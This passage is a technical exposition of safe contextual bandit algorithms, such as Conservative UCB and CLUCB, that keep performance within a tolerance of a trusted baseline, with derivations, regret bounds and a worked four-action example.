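# Safe contextual bandits with a performance constraint relative to a baseline action

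## The problem, the terms and a small example

A contextual bandit is a model of repeated decisions under uncertainty. In each round, an algorithm observes a context, which is the information available about the situation before it acts. It then chooses one action and receives a numerical reward for it, but never observes the rewards the other actions would have produced. The standard example is online advertising. In the version in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the context is a set of features of the web page a visitor is viewing, the actions are the advertisements the system could show, and the reward is a click. In a clinical trial, the context describes the patient and the action is a treatment. The chosen action does not affect which context arrives next, so the problem is simpler than general reinforcement learning, where an action can change later situations.

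A safe contextual bandit is a contextual bandit with a baseline policy that somebody already trusts. The algorithm may depart from the baseline only while its performance stays within a set tolerance of what the baseline would have achieved. This is difficult because the algorithm has to determine whether a departure would meet that constraint before it has good data on the alternatives.

An algorithm receives a reward only for the action it chooses, so it has to try an action to learn its value. Researchers call this exploration, while exploitation means choosing the action that looks best so far. *A Survey on Practical Applications of Multi-Armed and Contextual Bandits* (2019) gives a medical example of this choice, between trying a new drug and staying with the known one.

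Regret measures how well an algorithm handles that choice. Write r(x, a) for the expected reward of action a in context x, and a* for the best action in that context. After T rounds the regret is

R(T) = Σₜ [ r(xₜ, aₜ*) − r(xₜ, aₜ) ].

Because the formula uses expected rewards, luck in individual rounds does not affect regret. Definitions vary a little. *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (2018), for example, uses losses and compares the learner with the best policy in a chosen class. Under either definition, an algorithm is learning if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, and good algorithms for the linear problem described below have regret that grows roughly as √T. A policy that always plays a second-best action loses the same amount in every round, so its regret grows in proportion to T. An algorithm can stay safe by always following the trusted policy, so the difficulty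 is in learning while staying safe.

### Why a company or a clinic would want a floor

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a fictional company, Zonlex, whose manager wants a bandit algorithm to choose the content of its landing page. The company's engineers have refined the current strategy over years. The manager suspects that some alternative would earn more, but Zonlex needs its cash and cannot give up more than 10% of revenue at any time. A bandit algorithm has to experiment to become good, but standard ones experiment most at the start, when they have the least data, so the manager does not dare to deploy one.

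An A/B test on a tenth of the traffic would limit the loss. Wu and colleagues object that the test can take too long to find the best option when the top two have nearly equal rewards, and that stopping it early gives up the possible gain.

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar manager, who runs a learning algorithm beside the company's current strategy and will shut the algorithm down if the loss passes a threshold. The algorithm may well beat the current strategy eventually, but until then the loss has to stay within that threshold.

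Khezeli and Bitar (2019), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, describe a clinical setting where an algorithm searches for the best mixture of several treatments, using the best mixture known to date as its baseline. They quote a 2015 review which observed that no clinical trial had yet used the bandit model, despite decades of papers citing trials as motivation, and they suggest that a guarantee covering every decision might help. Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, go further and claim that such a guarantee keeps the experiment from harming any single patient. This claim is too strong because the guarantee concerns the expected reward of the chosen treatment, and a patient can respond badly to a treatment that works well on average. The guarantee also permits, by design, treatments that are slightly worse than the baseline.

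### The linear model and its confidence ellipsoid

If every context were a separate problem, an algorithm would have to start from nothing each time a new kind of user appeared. Most of the theory avoids this with a linear model. Each pair of context and action has a feature vector φ(x, a), a list of d numbers that might encode a user's device, the connection speed, the action and combinations of these. The expected reward is a weighted sum of the features:

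r(x, a) = ⟨θ*, φ(x, a)⟩.

The weights θ* are fixed and unknown, and the learner observes this value plus random noise. The learner can then use one trial to learn about every other action and context that shares its features. Kazerouni and colleagues use this model and also assume that all expected rewards lie between 0 and 1.

From its past observations the learner estimates θ* by regularised least squares. It picks the weights that minimise the squared prediction errors plus a penalty λ‖θ‖², which keeps the answer well defined while data are scarce. With φₛ and yₛ for the features and reward of past round s, the estimate is

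V = λI + Σₛ φₛφₛᵀ and θ̂ = V⁻¹ Σₛ yₛφₛ.

The matrix V summarises where the data lie in feature space. It is larger in directions that the learner has tried more often.

An estimate alone gives no safety, because it may be wrong. The learner therefore keeps a confidence set, which contains all the weight vectors that remain plausible given the data:

C = { θ : ‖θ − θ̂‖_V ≤ β }, where ‖z‖_V = √(zᵀVz).

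Geometrically this is an ellipsoid around θ̂, short in well-explored directions and long in the others. Its radius, in the form that Moradipari and colleagues use, is

β = R √( d · log( (1 + tL²/λ) / δ ) ) + √λ · S.

Here R bounds the scale of the noise, L bounds the length of the feature vectors, and S bounds the length of θ*. The round number is t, and δ is the probability of failure that the user accepts. The first term accounts for noise and grows very slowly with t. The second accounts for the bias from the penalty.

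Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011) proved in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* that, with this radius, the ellipsoid contains the true θ* in all rounds at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Ordinary regression intervals do not guarantee this, because a bandit algorithm chooses each new data point based on earlier rewards, which makes its data correlated. The proof requires noise that has mean zero given the past and tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian. *Linear Bandits with Non-i.i.d. Noise* (2025) treats noise that depends on earlier noise and also derives ellipsoids, but with a different radius. Under such noise, the standard β no longer guarantees the stated probability, so the safety guarantee no longer holds either.

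What a safe algorithm wants from the ellipsoid is the worst expected reward that an action could plausibly have. In words, this is the estimated reward minus a margin, and the margin is large when the action's features point in a direction with little data. In symbols,

lower bound = min over θ in C of ⟨θ, φ⟩ = ⟨θ̂, φ⟩ − β ‖φ‖_V⁻¹, where ‖φ‖_V⁻¹ = √(φᵀV⁻¹φ).

For any θ in the ellipsoid, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives |⟨θ − θ̂, φ⟩| ≤ ‖θ − θ̂‖_V · ‖φ‖_V⁻¹. The first factor is at most β, so the reward differs from its estimate by at most β‖φ‖_V⁻¹. The point θ̂ − βV⁻¹φ / ‖φ‖_V⁻¹ lies on the surface of the ellipsoid and gives a reward exactly that far below the estimate. The minimum reward over the ellipsoid is therefore ⟨θ̂, φ⟩ − β‖φ‖_V⁻¹, which can be computed directly for each action. Replacing the minus sign with a plus gives the upper bound.

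### Baseline, tolerance, floor and feasible sets

The trusted policy is called the baseline policy, and the action b it would take in the current context is the baseline action. The tolerance α, a number between 0 and 1, is the largest fraction of the baseline's performance that the algorithm may give up. The floor is therefore (1 − α) · r(x, b), and the slack is the difference between the baseline's expected reward and the floor. With no slack, the algorithm could only play actions it had already shown to be at least as good as the baseline.

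Many of the papers assume at first that the learner knows the baseline's expected reward, since a company that has run a policy for years has plenty of data on it. Kazerouni and colleagues caution that those data come from the baseline's own actions, so they may give accurate estimates of θ* in only a few directions, which may not be enough to predict the rewards of other actions.

The true feasible set for a context contains every action whose actual expected reward reaches the floor. No algorithm can compute it, because that would take θ*. What an algorithm can compute is an estimated feasible set. Moradipari and colleagues admit an action when its lower bound reaches the floor:

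⟨θ̂, φ(x, a)⟩ − β ‖φ(x, a)‖_V⁻¹ ≥ (1 − α) · r(x, b).

As long as the ellipsoid contains θ*, every action that passes this test is feasible. Early on, the test may reject every action, and the algorithm then plays the baseline action or, in the method of Moradipari and colleagues, a slightly perturbed version of it. A test on upper bounds would keep every feasible action but also let in some infeasible ones.

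### Four actions in one context

The numbers in this example are invented. In one context, the baseline action b has a known expected reward of 0.50. The tolerance is α = 0.1, so the floor is 0.45 and the slack is 0.05. Three other actions, A, B and C, have reward estimates of differing quality. Later sections use the same four actions to compare the algorithms.

| Action | True mean | Estimate | Lower bound | Upper bound | Truly feasible | Passes on lower bound | Passes on upper bound |
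|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.50 | known | 0.50 | 0.50 | yes | yes | yes |
| A | 0.62 | 0.61 ± 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.81 | yes | no | yes |
| B | 0.48 | 0.49 ± 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.52 | yes | yes | yes |
| C | 0.30 | 0.47 ± 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.72 | no | no | yes |

The true feasible set is {b, A, B}. The test on lower bounds accepts {b, B}, and the test on upper bounds accepts all four actions. The margin is there because a test on the estimates alone would also accept all four, including C, whose estimate of 0.47 is above the floor but whose true mean is 0.15 below it.

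The margin makes the cautious test reject A, by far the best action, because the algorithm does not yet know enough about it. B passes, although it is worse than the baseline, because the algorithm has measured it well. An algorithm restricted to {b, B} can do no better than play b, which loses 0.12 per round relative to A.

How long A stays excluded depends on how the algorithm can learn about it. Suppose each action has its own feature, shared with no other action, and λ = 1. The margin after n trials is then β/√(1 + n). With β set at 3 to keep the figures round, the margins in the table correspond to 224 trials of A, 9,999 of B and 143 of C, which could have come from an earlier experiment without a floor. If A's estimate stayed at 0.61 and β did not change, A would pass the test once its margin fell to 0.16, which would take another 127 trials. But the test forbids those trials, and playing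 b or B gives no information about A when they share no features, so A would stay excluded permanently. The exclusion can end only if the algorithm can learn about A in another way. Shared features can make this possible, since trials of b or B then narrow the interval around A as well. So can a rule that allows an occasional risky round, but whether a rule may do that depends on which constraint it has to meet.

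### The running total or every single round

Two constraints recur in the literature. The cumulative constraint, which Wu and colleagues and Kazerouni and colleagues introduced, concerns the total up to each round:

Σᵢ r(xᵢ, aᵢ) ≥ (1 − α) · Σᵢ r(xᵢ, bᵢ), summed over rounds 1 to t, for every t.

It has to hold at every t and not only at the end, because Zonlex needs its cash throughout. The per-round constraint, which Khezeli and Bitar were the first to study in this setting and which many papers call stage-wise, applies to each choice separately:

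r(xₜ, aₜ) ≥ (1 − α) · r(xₜ, bₜ) for every t.

Khezeli and Bitar state the constraint with a fixed threshold below the reward of one known baseline action. Both the cumulative and per-round forms remain in use. Deb's *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) applies the cumulative form to feedback from comparisons between two displayed items, and replaces an item's reward with its probability of beating the best available item. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) and *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) use the per-round form. The 2025 paper describes it as the more restrictive setting because it allows no free exploration.

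Meeting the floor in every round implies meeting the cumulative constraint, because summing the per-round inequalities for rounds 1 to t gives the cumulative one. When the data are random, an algorithm may miss the floor in round t with some probability δₜ. Khezeli and Bitar point out that if the δₜ sum to at most δ, the cumulative constraint holds in all rounds with probability at least 1 − δ. In their simulations they set δₜ = 0.6/(π²t²), which sums to 0.1 over an infinite run.

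A learner can satisfy the cumulative constraint and still violate the per-round one. Suppose it plays b three times and then C once. The expected total is 3 × 0.50 + 0.30 = 1.80, which exactly meets the requirement of 4 × 0.45 = 1.80, and the cumulative constraint also holds after each earlier round. But the fourth choice has an expected reward of 0.30, well below the per-round floor of 0.45. Each play of b adds 0.05 more than the constraint requires, and methods for the cumulative form track this surplus as a budget that can be used in later rounds.

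Khezeli and Bitar saw the same thing in a simulation. They set a floor at 80% of the baseline's reward and compared their own algorithm, which stays at or above the floor in every round, with CLUCB, the algorithm of Kazerouni and colleagues, which guarantees only the cumulative constraint. Over 250 independent runs, their own algorithm never went below the floor, while CLUCB did so early in learning, which its guarantee allows.

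*Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) describes the difference in terms of history. Under a cumulative constraint, the set of permitted actions depends on the reward the algorithm has collected so far, so C is not allowed in the first round but is allowed in the fourth. Under a per-round constraint, the true feasible set depends only on the context. The cumulative form suits Zonlex, since revenue from one visitor makes up for revenue lost on another. It suits a clinic poorly, because an algorithm that repeated the pattern above would give every fourth patient a treatment worth 0.30 and still satisfy the constraint, and those patients gain nothing from the good results of the other three.

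### Why the best action is always feasible under a single metric

A floor might seem to put the best action out of reach for good. When the constraint applies to the reward itself, and rewards are not negative, it cannot. Let a* be the best action in context x:

r(x, a*) ≥ r(x, b), because b is one of the actions that a* had to beat or equal.
r(x, b) ≥ (1 − α) · r(x, b), because r(x, b) ≥ 0 and α lies between 0 and 1.

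So a* reaches the floor in every context, and an algorithm that always played it would satisfy both constraints. The floor restricts only how an algorithm learns. Safe and unconstrained algorithms both aim to learn a*, so their regrets are comparable, and any extra regret of the safe one comes from learning a* more carefully.

The constraint requires that the baseline's expected reward not be negative. If the baseline earned −1, a tolerance of 0.1 would put the floor at −0.9, and the baseline itself would violate the constraint. Kazerouni and colleagues exclude this case by keeping expected rewards between 0 and 1, and Moradipari and colleagues also assume a positive minimum for the baseline. A firm that measures profit, which can be negative, could add a constant to all its rewards, but 10% of the shifted baseline is more than 10% of the original, so the same tolerance would allow a larger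 loss than the manager intended.

The proof no longer holds when the constraint protects a second metric. Pacchiano and colleagues mention an item that a customer is very likely to click on but that reduces watch time, and a drug that relieves a symptom but causes too many side effects. The action with the highest reward may then permanently violate the limit, so they measure regret against the best action that respects it. If A earned its 0.62 in clicks but pushed watch time below the limit set for it, and the other actions respected that limit, the target in the example would drop to b at 0.50, and more data would only confirm that A is not allowed.

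## Conservative UCB and the running reward budget

Earlier work on protecting a baseline required the total reward to reach a minimum only at a fixed final time. Wu and colleagues designed Conservative UCB to meet a stricter constraint, which requires the total reward so far to meet its minimum after every round.

Conservative UCB was designed for a setting without contexts. In every round, the learner chooses between one baseline action, called the default arm, and K alternatives. The baseline's expected reward is μ₀ and that of alternative i is μᵢ. Kazerouni and colleagues later extended the method to baselines that change with the context.

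### The budget and the test

The budget after t rounds is the total expected reward so far, minus the minimum that the constraint requires:

Zₜ = Σₛ μ(aₛ) − (1 − α) · t · μ₀, summed over rounds 1 to t.

The constraint holds as long as Zₜ never drops below zero. Each play of the baseline adds the slack, αμ₀, to the budget. An alternative adds to the budget if its mean is above the floor and reduces it if its mean is below. With a tolerance of 10%, nine rounds of Zonlex's current landing page build enough budget for one round that earns nothing. In the four-action example, b adds 0.05, A adds 0.17, B adds 0.03 and C subtracts 0.15.

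The learner does not know the alternatives' means, so it cannot compute Zₜ. Conservative UCB works with a lower bound on it instead. UCB stands for upper confidence bound, a standard bandit method that always plays the action with the highest upper bound. In round t, Conservative UCB does the following:

1. For each alternative, it takes the average reward seen so far and adds and subtracts a margin of √(ψ/nᵢ), where nᵢ is the number of times it has played that alternative. A simple choice for ψ is 2·log(K·nᵢ³/δ). If the learner knows μ₀, both bounds for the baseline equal μ₀.
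2. It finds the action J with the highest upper bound, which is the action that ordinary UCB would play.
3. It computes what the budget would be, at worst, if it played J now. This is the sum of the lower bounds of all the actions it has played, plus the lower bound of J, minus (1 − α)·t·μ₀.
4. If the result is zero or more, it plays J. Otherwise it plays the baseline.

The algorithm picks a candidate using upper confidence bounds, then uses lower confidence bounds to check whether playing it would satisfy the performance constraint. Step 3 applies the current lower bounds to all past plays, so when new data raise the lower bound of A, the reward credited to every earlier play of A also rises.

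The check in step 3 is equivalent to checking whether J's lower bound is at least the floor minus the budget estimated so far. The estimated feasible set therefore contains every action whose lower bound meets this reduced floor, and the set grows as the budget grows. Conservative UCB tests only one candidate instead of computing the whole set, and plays the baseline if that candidate fails.

The safety guarantee follows by induction. While all the confidence intervals contain the true means, the computed budget never exceeds the real one, so playing an alternative that passes the check leaves the real budget at zero or above. Playing the baseline only adds to the budget. The intervals are valid in all rounds with probability at least 1 − δ, so the constraint also holds with at least that probability. A user who prefers a guarantee on the average over many runs can set δ = 1/T and lower the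 tolerance slightly, to (α − δ)/(1 − δ). Wu and colleagues show that the regret keeps the same order.

The guarantee covers expected revenue, so bad luck could still push Zonlex's actual revenue below 90%. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) instead applies the constraint to the rewards received.

### The four actions, round by round

Suppose the intervals in the four-action example stay fixed. A has the highest upper bound, 0.81, so the algorithm proposes A in every round.

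| Round | Lower bounds of earlier plays | With A added | Required total | Worst-case budget | Action played |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.45 | −0.04 | b |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.01 | A |
| 3 | 0.91 | 1.32 | 1.35 | −0.03 | b |
| 4 | 1.41 | 1.82 | 1.80 | 0.02 | A |

Each play of b adds 0.05 to the computed budget and each play of A subtracts 0.04, so each pair adds 0.01. By round 9 the surplus has reached 0.04, which is enough for a second play of A in a row. If the algorithm had proposed C in round 1, C's lower bound of 0.22 would have left a shortfall of 0.23, which would take five plays of b to cover. B would have passed the check in round 1 because its lower bound is 0.46, but the algorithm did not propose it.

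In practice the intervals shrink as trials accumulate. If A's margin falls at the rate described for this example and its estimate stays at 0.61, the algorithm rejects A 22 times in all. Each rejection adds 0.12 to the regret, for a total of 2.64. The cumulative constraint thus allows the 127 trials of A that a per-round test would forbid.

Wu and colleagues also consider a variant that plays the action with the highest lower bound, instead of the baseline, when the algorithm rejects UCB's choice. They recommend it in practice because it adds at least as much to the budget and incurs less regret. It improves regret by at most a constant factor, because UCB spreads its plays fairly evenly until it can rule actions out. By the time an alternative has been shown to be better than the baseline, the cautious phase is nearly over.

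### What the constraint costs in regret

The obvious way to meet the constraint is to build up a reward budget before exploring. Wu and colleagues call this BudgetFirst. Ordinary UCB has a worst-case regret of about √(KT), ignoring logarithmic factors. BudgetFirst plays the baseline until its budget reaches that amount, which takes √(KT)/(αμ₀) rounds, and then runs UCB without further checks. If the baseline is much worse than the best action, each of these baseline rounds adds a constant amount of regret, so the constraint multiplies the worst-case regret by 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 when α = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.5.

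Conservative UCB explores as soon as it can afford to, and its regret is of order

√(KTL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where L is a logarithmic factor in T, K and 1/δ. Ordinary UCB has the first term too. The second is the price of the constraint, and apart from the logarithm it does not grow with the number of rounds. For K = 4, T = 10,000 and the same slack of 0.05, and again leaving out logarithms and constants, BudgetFirst would spend 4,000 rounds saving, while the extra term for Conservative UCB is 80.

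The extra term comes from counting how often the algorithm falls back on the baseline. Consider the last round in which it did so. The computed budget was too low for the candidate, even though every earlier play of the baseline had added αμ₀, so the alternatives must have used up nearly all of those savings. After nᵢ plays, alternative i has used up roughly

nᵢ · ((1 − α)μ₀ − μᵢ) + √(L·nᵢ).

The first part is the actual shortfall below the floor, which is negative for an alternative above the floor. The second part comes from uncertainty, because the algorithm counts each play only at its lower bound. UCB stops playing a poor alternative after about 4L/Δᵢ² trials, where Δᵢ is its gap to the best action. A good alternative's surplus over the floor eventually offsets the second part, as happens with A in the example. The total that the alternatives can use up is therefore limited, and so is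 the number of baseline plays needed to offset it.

### No algorithm can do much better

Wu and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Suppose an algorithm meets the constraint in expectation whatever the alternatives' means are. Then for some set of means its expected regret is at least

max { K / (51.5·αμ₀), √(KT) / 7.2 }.

This matches the regret of Conservative UCB up to constant and logarithmic factors. The theorem requires that T be large enough relative to K and 1/α, and that μ₀ not be too close to 0 or 1.

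The proof compares two kinds of environment. In the first, all K alternatives are worse than the baseline by Δ. In the second, one of them is better by Δ. To tell the two apart, the learner must play each alternative about 1/(4Δ²) times. In the first environment each play loses Δ, for a total loss of K/(4Δ), but the constraint allows a loss of at most αμ₀T. If Δ is as small as K/(4αμ₀T), the learner therefore cannot play the alternatives often enough to tell which environment it is in. In the second environment it will then often miss the better alternative and lose about Δ in most of the T rounds, for a total of roughly ΔT = K/(4αμ₀), which does not depend on T.

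This argument uses the constraint only in the last round, so the same lower bound applies to a company that checks its total only at the end. In the worst case, requiring the total to stay above the minimum throughout therefore increases regret by no more than constant and logarithmic factors. Typical cases can differ, because a learner that has to meet the minimum only at the end can explore early and make up the loss later.

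The tolerance α affects the lower bound only when the first term is larger than the second. With K = 4, T = 10,000 and μ₀ = 0.5, this happens only if α is below about 0.6%. At Zonlex's 10%, the lower bound is the same as for an unconstrained learner.

### When caution is cheap

The worst case hides large differences between problems. Write Δ₀ for the gap between the baseline and the best action. Wu and colleagues bound the extra regret more precisely by

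(6L / αμ₀) · Σᵢ Δ₀ / max{Δᵢ, Δ₀ − Δᵢ},

plus a smaller term. A fallback to a nearly optimal baseline loses little, and the learner quickly discards alternatives that are clearly bad. In the example, Δ₀ is 0.12 and the three alternatives contribute 1 (A), 0.86 (B) and 0.38 (C) to the sum, or 2.23 together. If b had a mean of 0.61 instead of 0.50, B and C would contribute 0.07 and 0.03.

A would still contribute 1, however, because Δᵢ is zero for the best action, which makes its term Δ₀/Δ₀ for any baseline. The formula therefore falls from about K units to about one, whereas Wu and colleagues' discussion suggests that it falls to zero. Their proof contains a tighter intermediate step, in which the best action uses up a budget of order L/(Δ₀ + αμ₀). With that step, the best action's contribution to the regret also shrinks once the baseline's gap is smaller than the slack.

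### When the baseline's mean is unknown

A company may not know exactly what its current strategy earns, so Wu and colleagues give the baseline its own confidence interval. The budget check uses the interval's upper bound, even for past plays of the baseline, where a lower bound would normally be the pessimistic choice. This is because the budget adds μ₀ for each of the n₀ rounds in which the learner played the baseline and subtracts a required total of (1 − α)tμ₀, so the overall coefficient of μ₀ is n₀ − (1 − α)t. If this is negative, a higher μ₀ makes the budget smaller, so the upper bound is pessimistic. If it is zero or positive, the baseline plays alone already satisfy the constraint.

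Suppose the learner knows b only as 0.50 ± 0.05. After one play of b, the check for A gives 0.41 + (1 − 1.8) × 0.55 = −0.03, so the algorithm does not play A. After two plays, the check gives 0.41 + (2 − 2.7) × 0.55 = 0.025, and A passes. The uncertainty about b therefore requires one more play of the baseline than if b were known exactly. It also raises the constant in the regret bound from 6 to 7.

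### The simulations

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithms on a problem with a baseline mean of 0.5 and alternatives at 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, averaging each result over about 4,000 runs. In one experiment they fixed T at 10,000 and varied α from 0 to 1, and in another they fixed α at 0.1 and varied T. The average regret of Conservative UCB rose as α approached zero. At α = 0.1, its regret came close to that of ordinary UCB when T was large. Not knowing μ₀ made little difference. BudgetFirst had to build a large budget before it could explore.

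These results matter because the theorem guarantees very little at this scale. For T = 10,000 and α = 0.1, the explicit regret bound is about 6,500, even with the tighter of the two interval widths that Wu and colleagues offer. Playing the baseline in every round would give a regret of only 1,000.

They also ran Unbalanced MOSS, which Lattimore (2015) introduced in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*. The user specifies how much regret to accept relative to each action, and the algorithm subtracts a matching handicap from that action's score, so that it needs more evidence before it prefers a handicapped action to the baseline. Unbalanced MOSS had very low regret in the simulations, but it controls the total only in the last round and only in expectation, and it broke the constraint in early rounds. It also needs to know μ₀ in advance. The comparison gives an idea of how much regret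 the requirement to stay above the minimum in every round adds in practice, which the lower bound does not capture.

*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) reports the reward budget over time in simulations where each reward is 0 or 1. The budget of ordinary UCB became negative in the early rounds, when UCB explores most. The algorithms that check the constraint in every round never violated it.

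### Does a fractional floor tolerate a linear loss?

Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World*, object to constraints of this kind. They argue that a floor at a fraction (1 − α) of the baseline's return allows regret relative to the optimal policy to grow linearly with the number of rounds T, on the order of αT. Their algorithm, COMPASS-Hedge, is designed so that its total loss relative to the baseline hardly grows with time.

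The constraint permits a loss that grows linearly with T. A learner that always played an action worth exactly 0.45 would satisfy it and lose 0.05 per round relative to b, or 500 over 10,000 rounds. The permitted loss is αμ₀T relative to the baseline and (Δ₀ + αμ₀)T relative to the optimal policy, or 0.17 per round in the example. Even with a tolerance of zero, a learner could play b forever and lose 0.12 per round relative to the optimal policy.

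Conservative UCB's regret relative to the best action grows roughly as √T, so its average loss per round goes to zero. If the baseline is not the best action, the algorithm's total reward eventually overtakes the baseline's. If the baseline is the best action, the algorithm can still lose an amount of order √(KTL) while it rules out the alternatives, but this loss also grows sublinearly in T. The objection is therefore right that the constraint alone permits a permanent 10% loss, but Conservative UCB does not incur one. A company that wants to rule out such a loss needs both the constraint and a regret guarantee.

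The objection is stronger over short runs. In the first 10,000 rounds of the simulated problem, the regret bound of 6,500 is too loose to be useful, so the best guaranteed limit on the loss relative to the baseline is the linear one, 500. The regret bound becomes the tighter limit only after on the order of KL/(αμ₀)² rounds.

A nearly constant loss relative to the baseline would be a stronger guarantee, but in a bandit problem it forces a much larger worst-case regret relative to some other action. Lattimore proved that if an algorithm's worst-case regret relative to one action is at most B, then its worst-case regret relative to some other action is at least of order KT/B. He describes all the achievable combinations, up to constants, and calls the set the Pareto regret frontier. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, an algorithm can have a regret of 100 relative to each.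 Reducing the first to 10 raises the second to 1,000. If the first stays constant as T grows, the second grows linearly in T.

*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) uses a two-action proof to show why a small loss budget B leads to high regret. Suppose the alternative is either better or worse than the baseline by ε = 1/(22B). If it is worse, each trial loses ε, so a learner that may lose only B can try it at most B/ε = 22B² times. That is too few trials to tell reliably whether the alternative is better or worse. If it is better, the learner plays the baseline in at least half of the T rounds with probability above 0.13, and its regret is at least T/(330B). The argument applies as long as B is below √T/30. If B grows only as log T, the regret relative to the better action is at least of order T/log T, which is nearly linear.

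With a linear allowance, B = αμ₀T, the KT/B in Lattimore's formula becomes K/(αμ₀), the first term in the lower bound of Wu and colleagues. They note that their result almost follows from his, except that his proof assumes the learner does not know μ₀. An allowance that grows in proportion to T permits exploration that a constant one does not, so the extra regret from the constraint does not grow with T.

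Lattimore's result applies to bandit feedback, so it does not cover COMPASS-Hedge, which assumes that the learner sees after each round what every action would have earned, as an investor does with stock prices. The learner can therefore learn about the alternatives while it plays the baseline, and its loss relative to the baseline grows at most as log² T. Zonlex does not see what the actions it passed over would have earned.

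The other way to avoid the result is to have a baseline policy that already tries every action. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) proves that under bandit feedback, an algorithm can keep its expected loss relative to the baseline at 1 or less if the baseline plays every action with at least some probability p. Its regret relative to the best action is then of order √T/p, up to logarithms. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* relaxes the condition for actions made of several parts, such as routes made of road links. The baseline then has to use every link sometimes, but not every route, and the loss relative to it grows as log T. Zonlex could use such a method if its engineers already rotated through all the candidate pages, but not if its baseline were a single fixed page.

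## CLUCB and a baseline that changes with the context

Conservative UCB compares every alternative with one fixed baseline action. A company's current strategy often varies with the context and may, for example, show one page to desktop visitors and another to phone visitors. Wu and colleagues expected their approach to carry over to contextual bandits. Kazerouni and colleagues extended it to the linear model with an algorithm called conservative linear UCB (CLUCB).

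In this setting, a baseline policy picks an action bₜ for each context xₜ, and the learner knows that action's expected reward. The budget works as before, but it is now a single sum over rounds in all contexts. Playing the baseline in context x adds α · r(x, b) to the budget, so it adds more in contexts where the baseline earns more.

Suppose the four-action example describes visitors on desktops, and a second context describes visitors on phones. On phones the trusted policy plays B, which earns 0.30 there. The feature vector of A on phones is 0.8 times its feature vector on desktops, so under the model A earns 80% as much on phones, and its interval is also 80% as wide.

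| Context | Baseline action | Its reward | Floor | Slack | True mean of A | Interval for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | b | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.41 to 0.81 |
| Phone | B | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.496 | 0.328 to 0.648 |

### The test

In each round CLUCB takes as its candidate a′ the action with the highest upper confidence bound, exactly as linear UCB would. It also keeps a vector z, the sum of the feature vectors of all the candidates it has played so far. It plays the new candidate if

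min over θ in C of ⟨θ, z + φ(xₜ, a′)⟩ + Σ r(xᵢ, bᵢ) over earlier baseline rounds ≥ (1 − α) · Σ r(xᵢ, bᵢ) over rounds 1 to t,

and otherwise plays bₜ. The estimated feasible set for a context contains every action that would pass this test, but CLUCB tests only the candidate. The minimum has the same closed form as the lower bound of a single action, ⟨θ̂, z + φ⟩ − β‖z + φ‖_V⁻¹, so one calculation covers the whole history.

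This minimum uses one weight vector θ for all the plays, whereas Conservative UCB adds up a separate lower bound for each action. The joint minimum is less pessimistic because no single θ in the ellipsoid gives every action its lowest possible value. Suppose a learner has played two actions with separate features 100 times each, with β = 3 and λ = 1. Adding the separate lower bounds subtracts 59.7 from the estimated total, while the joint minimum subtracts 42.2.

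If the ellipsoid contains θ* in every round, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ, then CLUCB meets the cumulative constraint in every round. The constraint permits CLUCB to lose a fraction α of the baseline's total reward, and a much larger fraction in a single round, so Kazerouni and colleagues overstate the guarantee when they also describe it as performing no worse than the baseline at all rounds.

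CLUCB starts slowly because its confidence set initially contains every weight vector of length at most S. The lowest reward these vectors predict is negative, even though true rewards lie between 0 and 1. If this lowest reward is −1, a learner on desktops has to play b 29 times before its first candidate passes. Replacing negative lower bounds with zero would reduce this to 9.

CLUCB also updates its ellipsoid only after it plays a candidate. Kazerouni and colleagues reason that playing the baseline, whose expected reward is already known, teaches the learner nothing new about θ*, and they explain that leaving out its data mainly keeps the analysis simple. The known reward does restrict θ*, since ⟨θ*, φ(x, b)⟩ must equal it, but CLUCB does not use this restriction either.

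### How a trial on a phone helps on a desktop

Because all actions in all contexts share the weights θ*, a play of an action with features φ also narrows the intervals of others. For another pair of context and action with features φ′, the squared width ‖φ′‖²_V⁻¹ falls by

(φ′ᵀV⁻¹φ)² / (1 + φᵀV⁻¹φ).

The reduction is zero only if φ′ᵀV⁻¹φ is zero, as it is when each action has its own separate feature.

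In the example, one trial of A on a phone counts as 0.8² = 0.64 of a trial on a desktop. If the estimate stays at 0.61 and β at 3, 198 trials on phones narrow the desktop margin from 0.20 to 0.16, as 127 trials on desktops would. A's lower bound on desktops then reaches the floor of 0.45. Even a test that applies the floor in every round would allow those phone trials, because A's lower bound on phones, 0.328, is already above the floor there. A is therefore no longer permanently excluded, unlike in the original example.

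The shared budget helps sooner. Suppose A has the highest upper bound in both contexts and the first visitor uses a phone. CLUCB plays A, which adds at least 0.058 to the budget. If the second visitor uses a desktop, A's lower bound is 0.04 below the floor, so CLUCB can play A again and still have at least 0.018 left in the budget. As long as visitors keep alternating, CLUCB never needs to play the baseline.

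The faster learning and the guarantee both depend on the linear model. If A's reward on phones were unrelated to its reward on desktops, the narrower desktop interval could exclude the true value, and the test could then approve an action that breaks the constraint.

### Splitting the regret

CLUCB either plays linear UCB's candidate or plays the baseline, so its regret is the sum over those two kinds of round:

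R(T) = Σ over candidate rounds [ r(xₜ, aₜ*) − r(xₜ, aₜ) ] + Σ over baseline rounds [ r(xₜ, aₜ*) − r(xₜ, bₜ) ].

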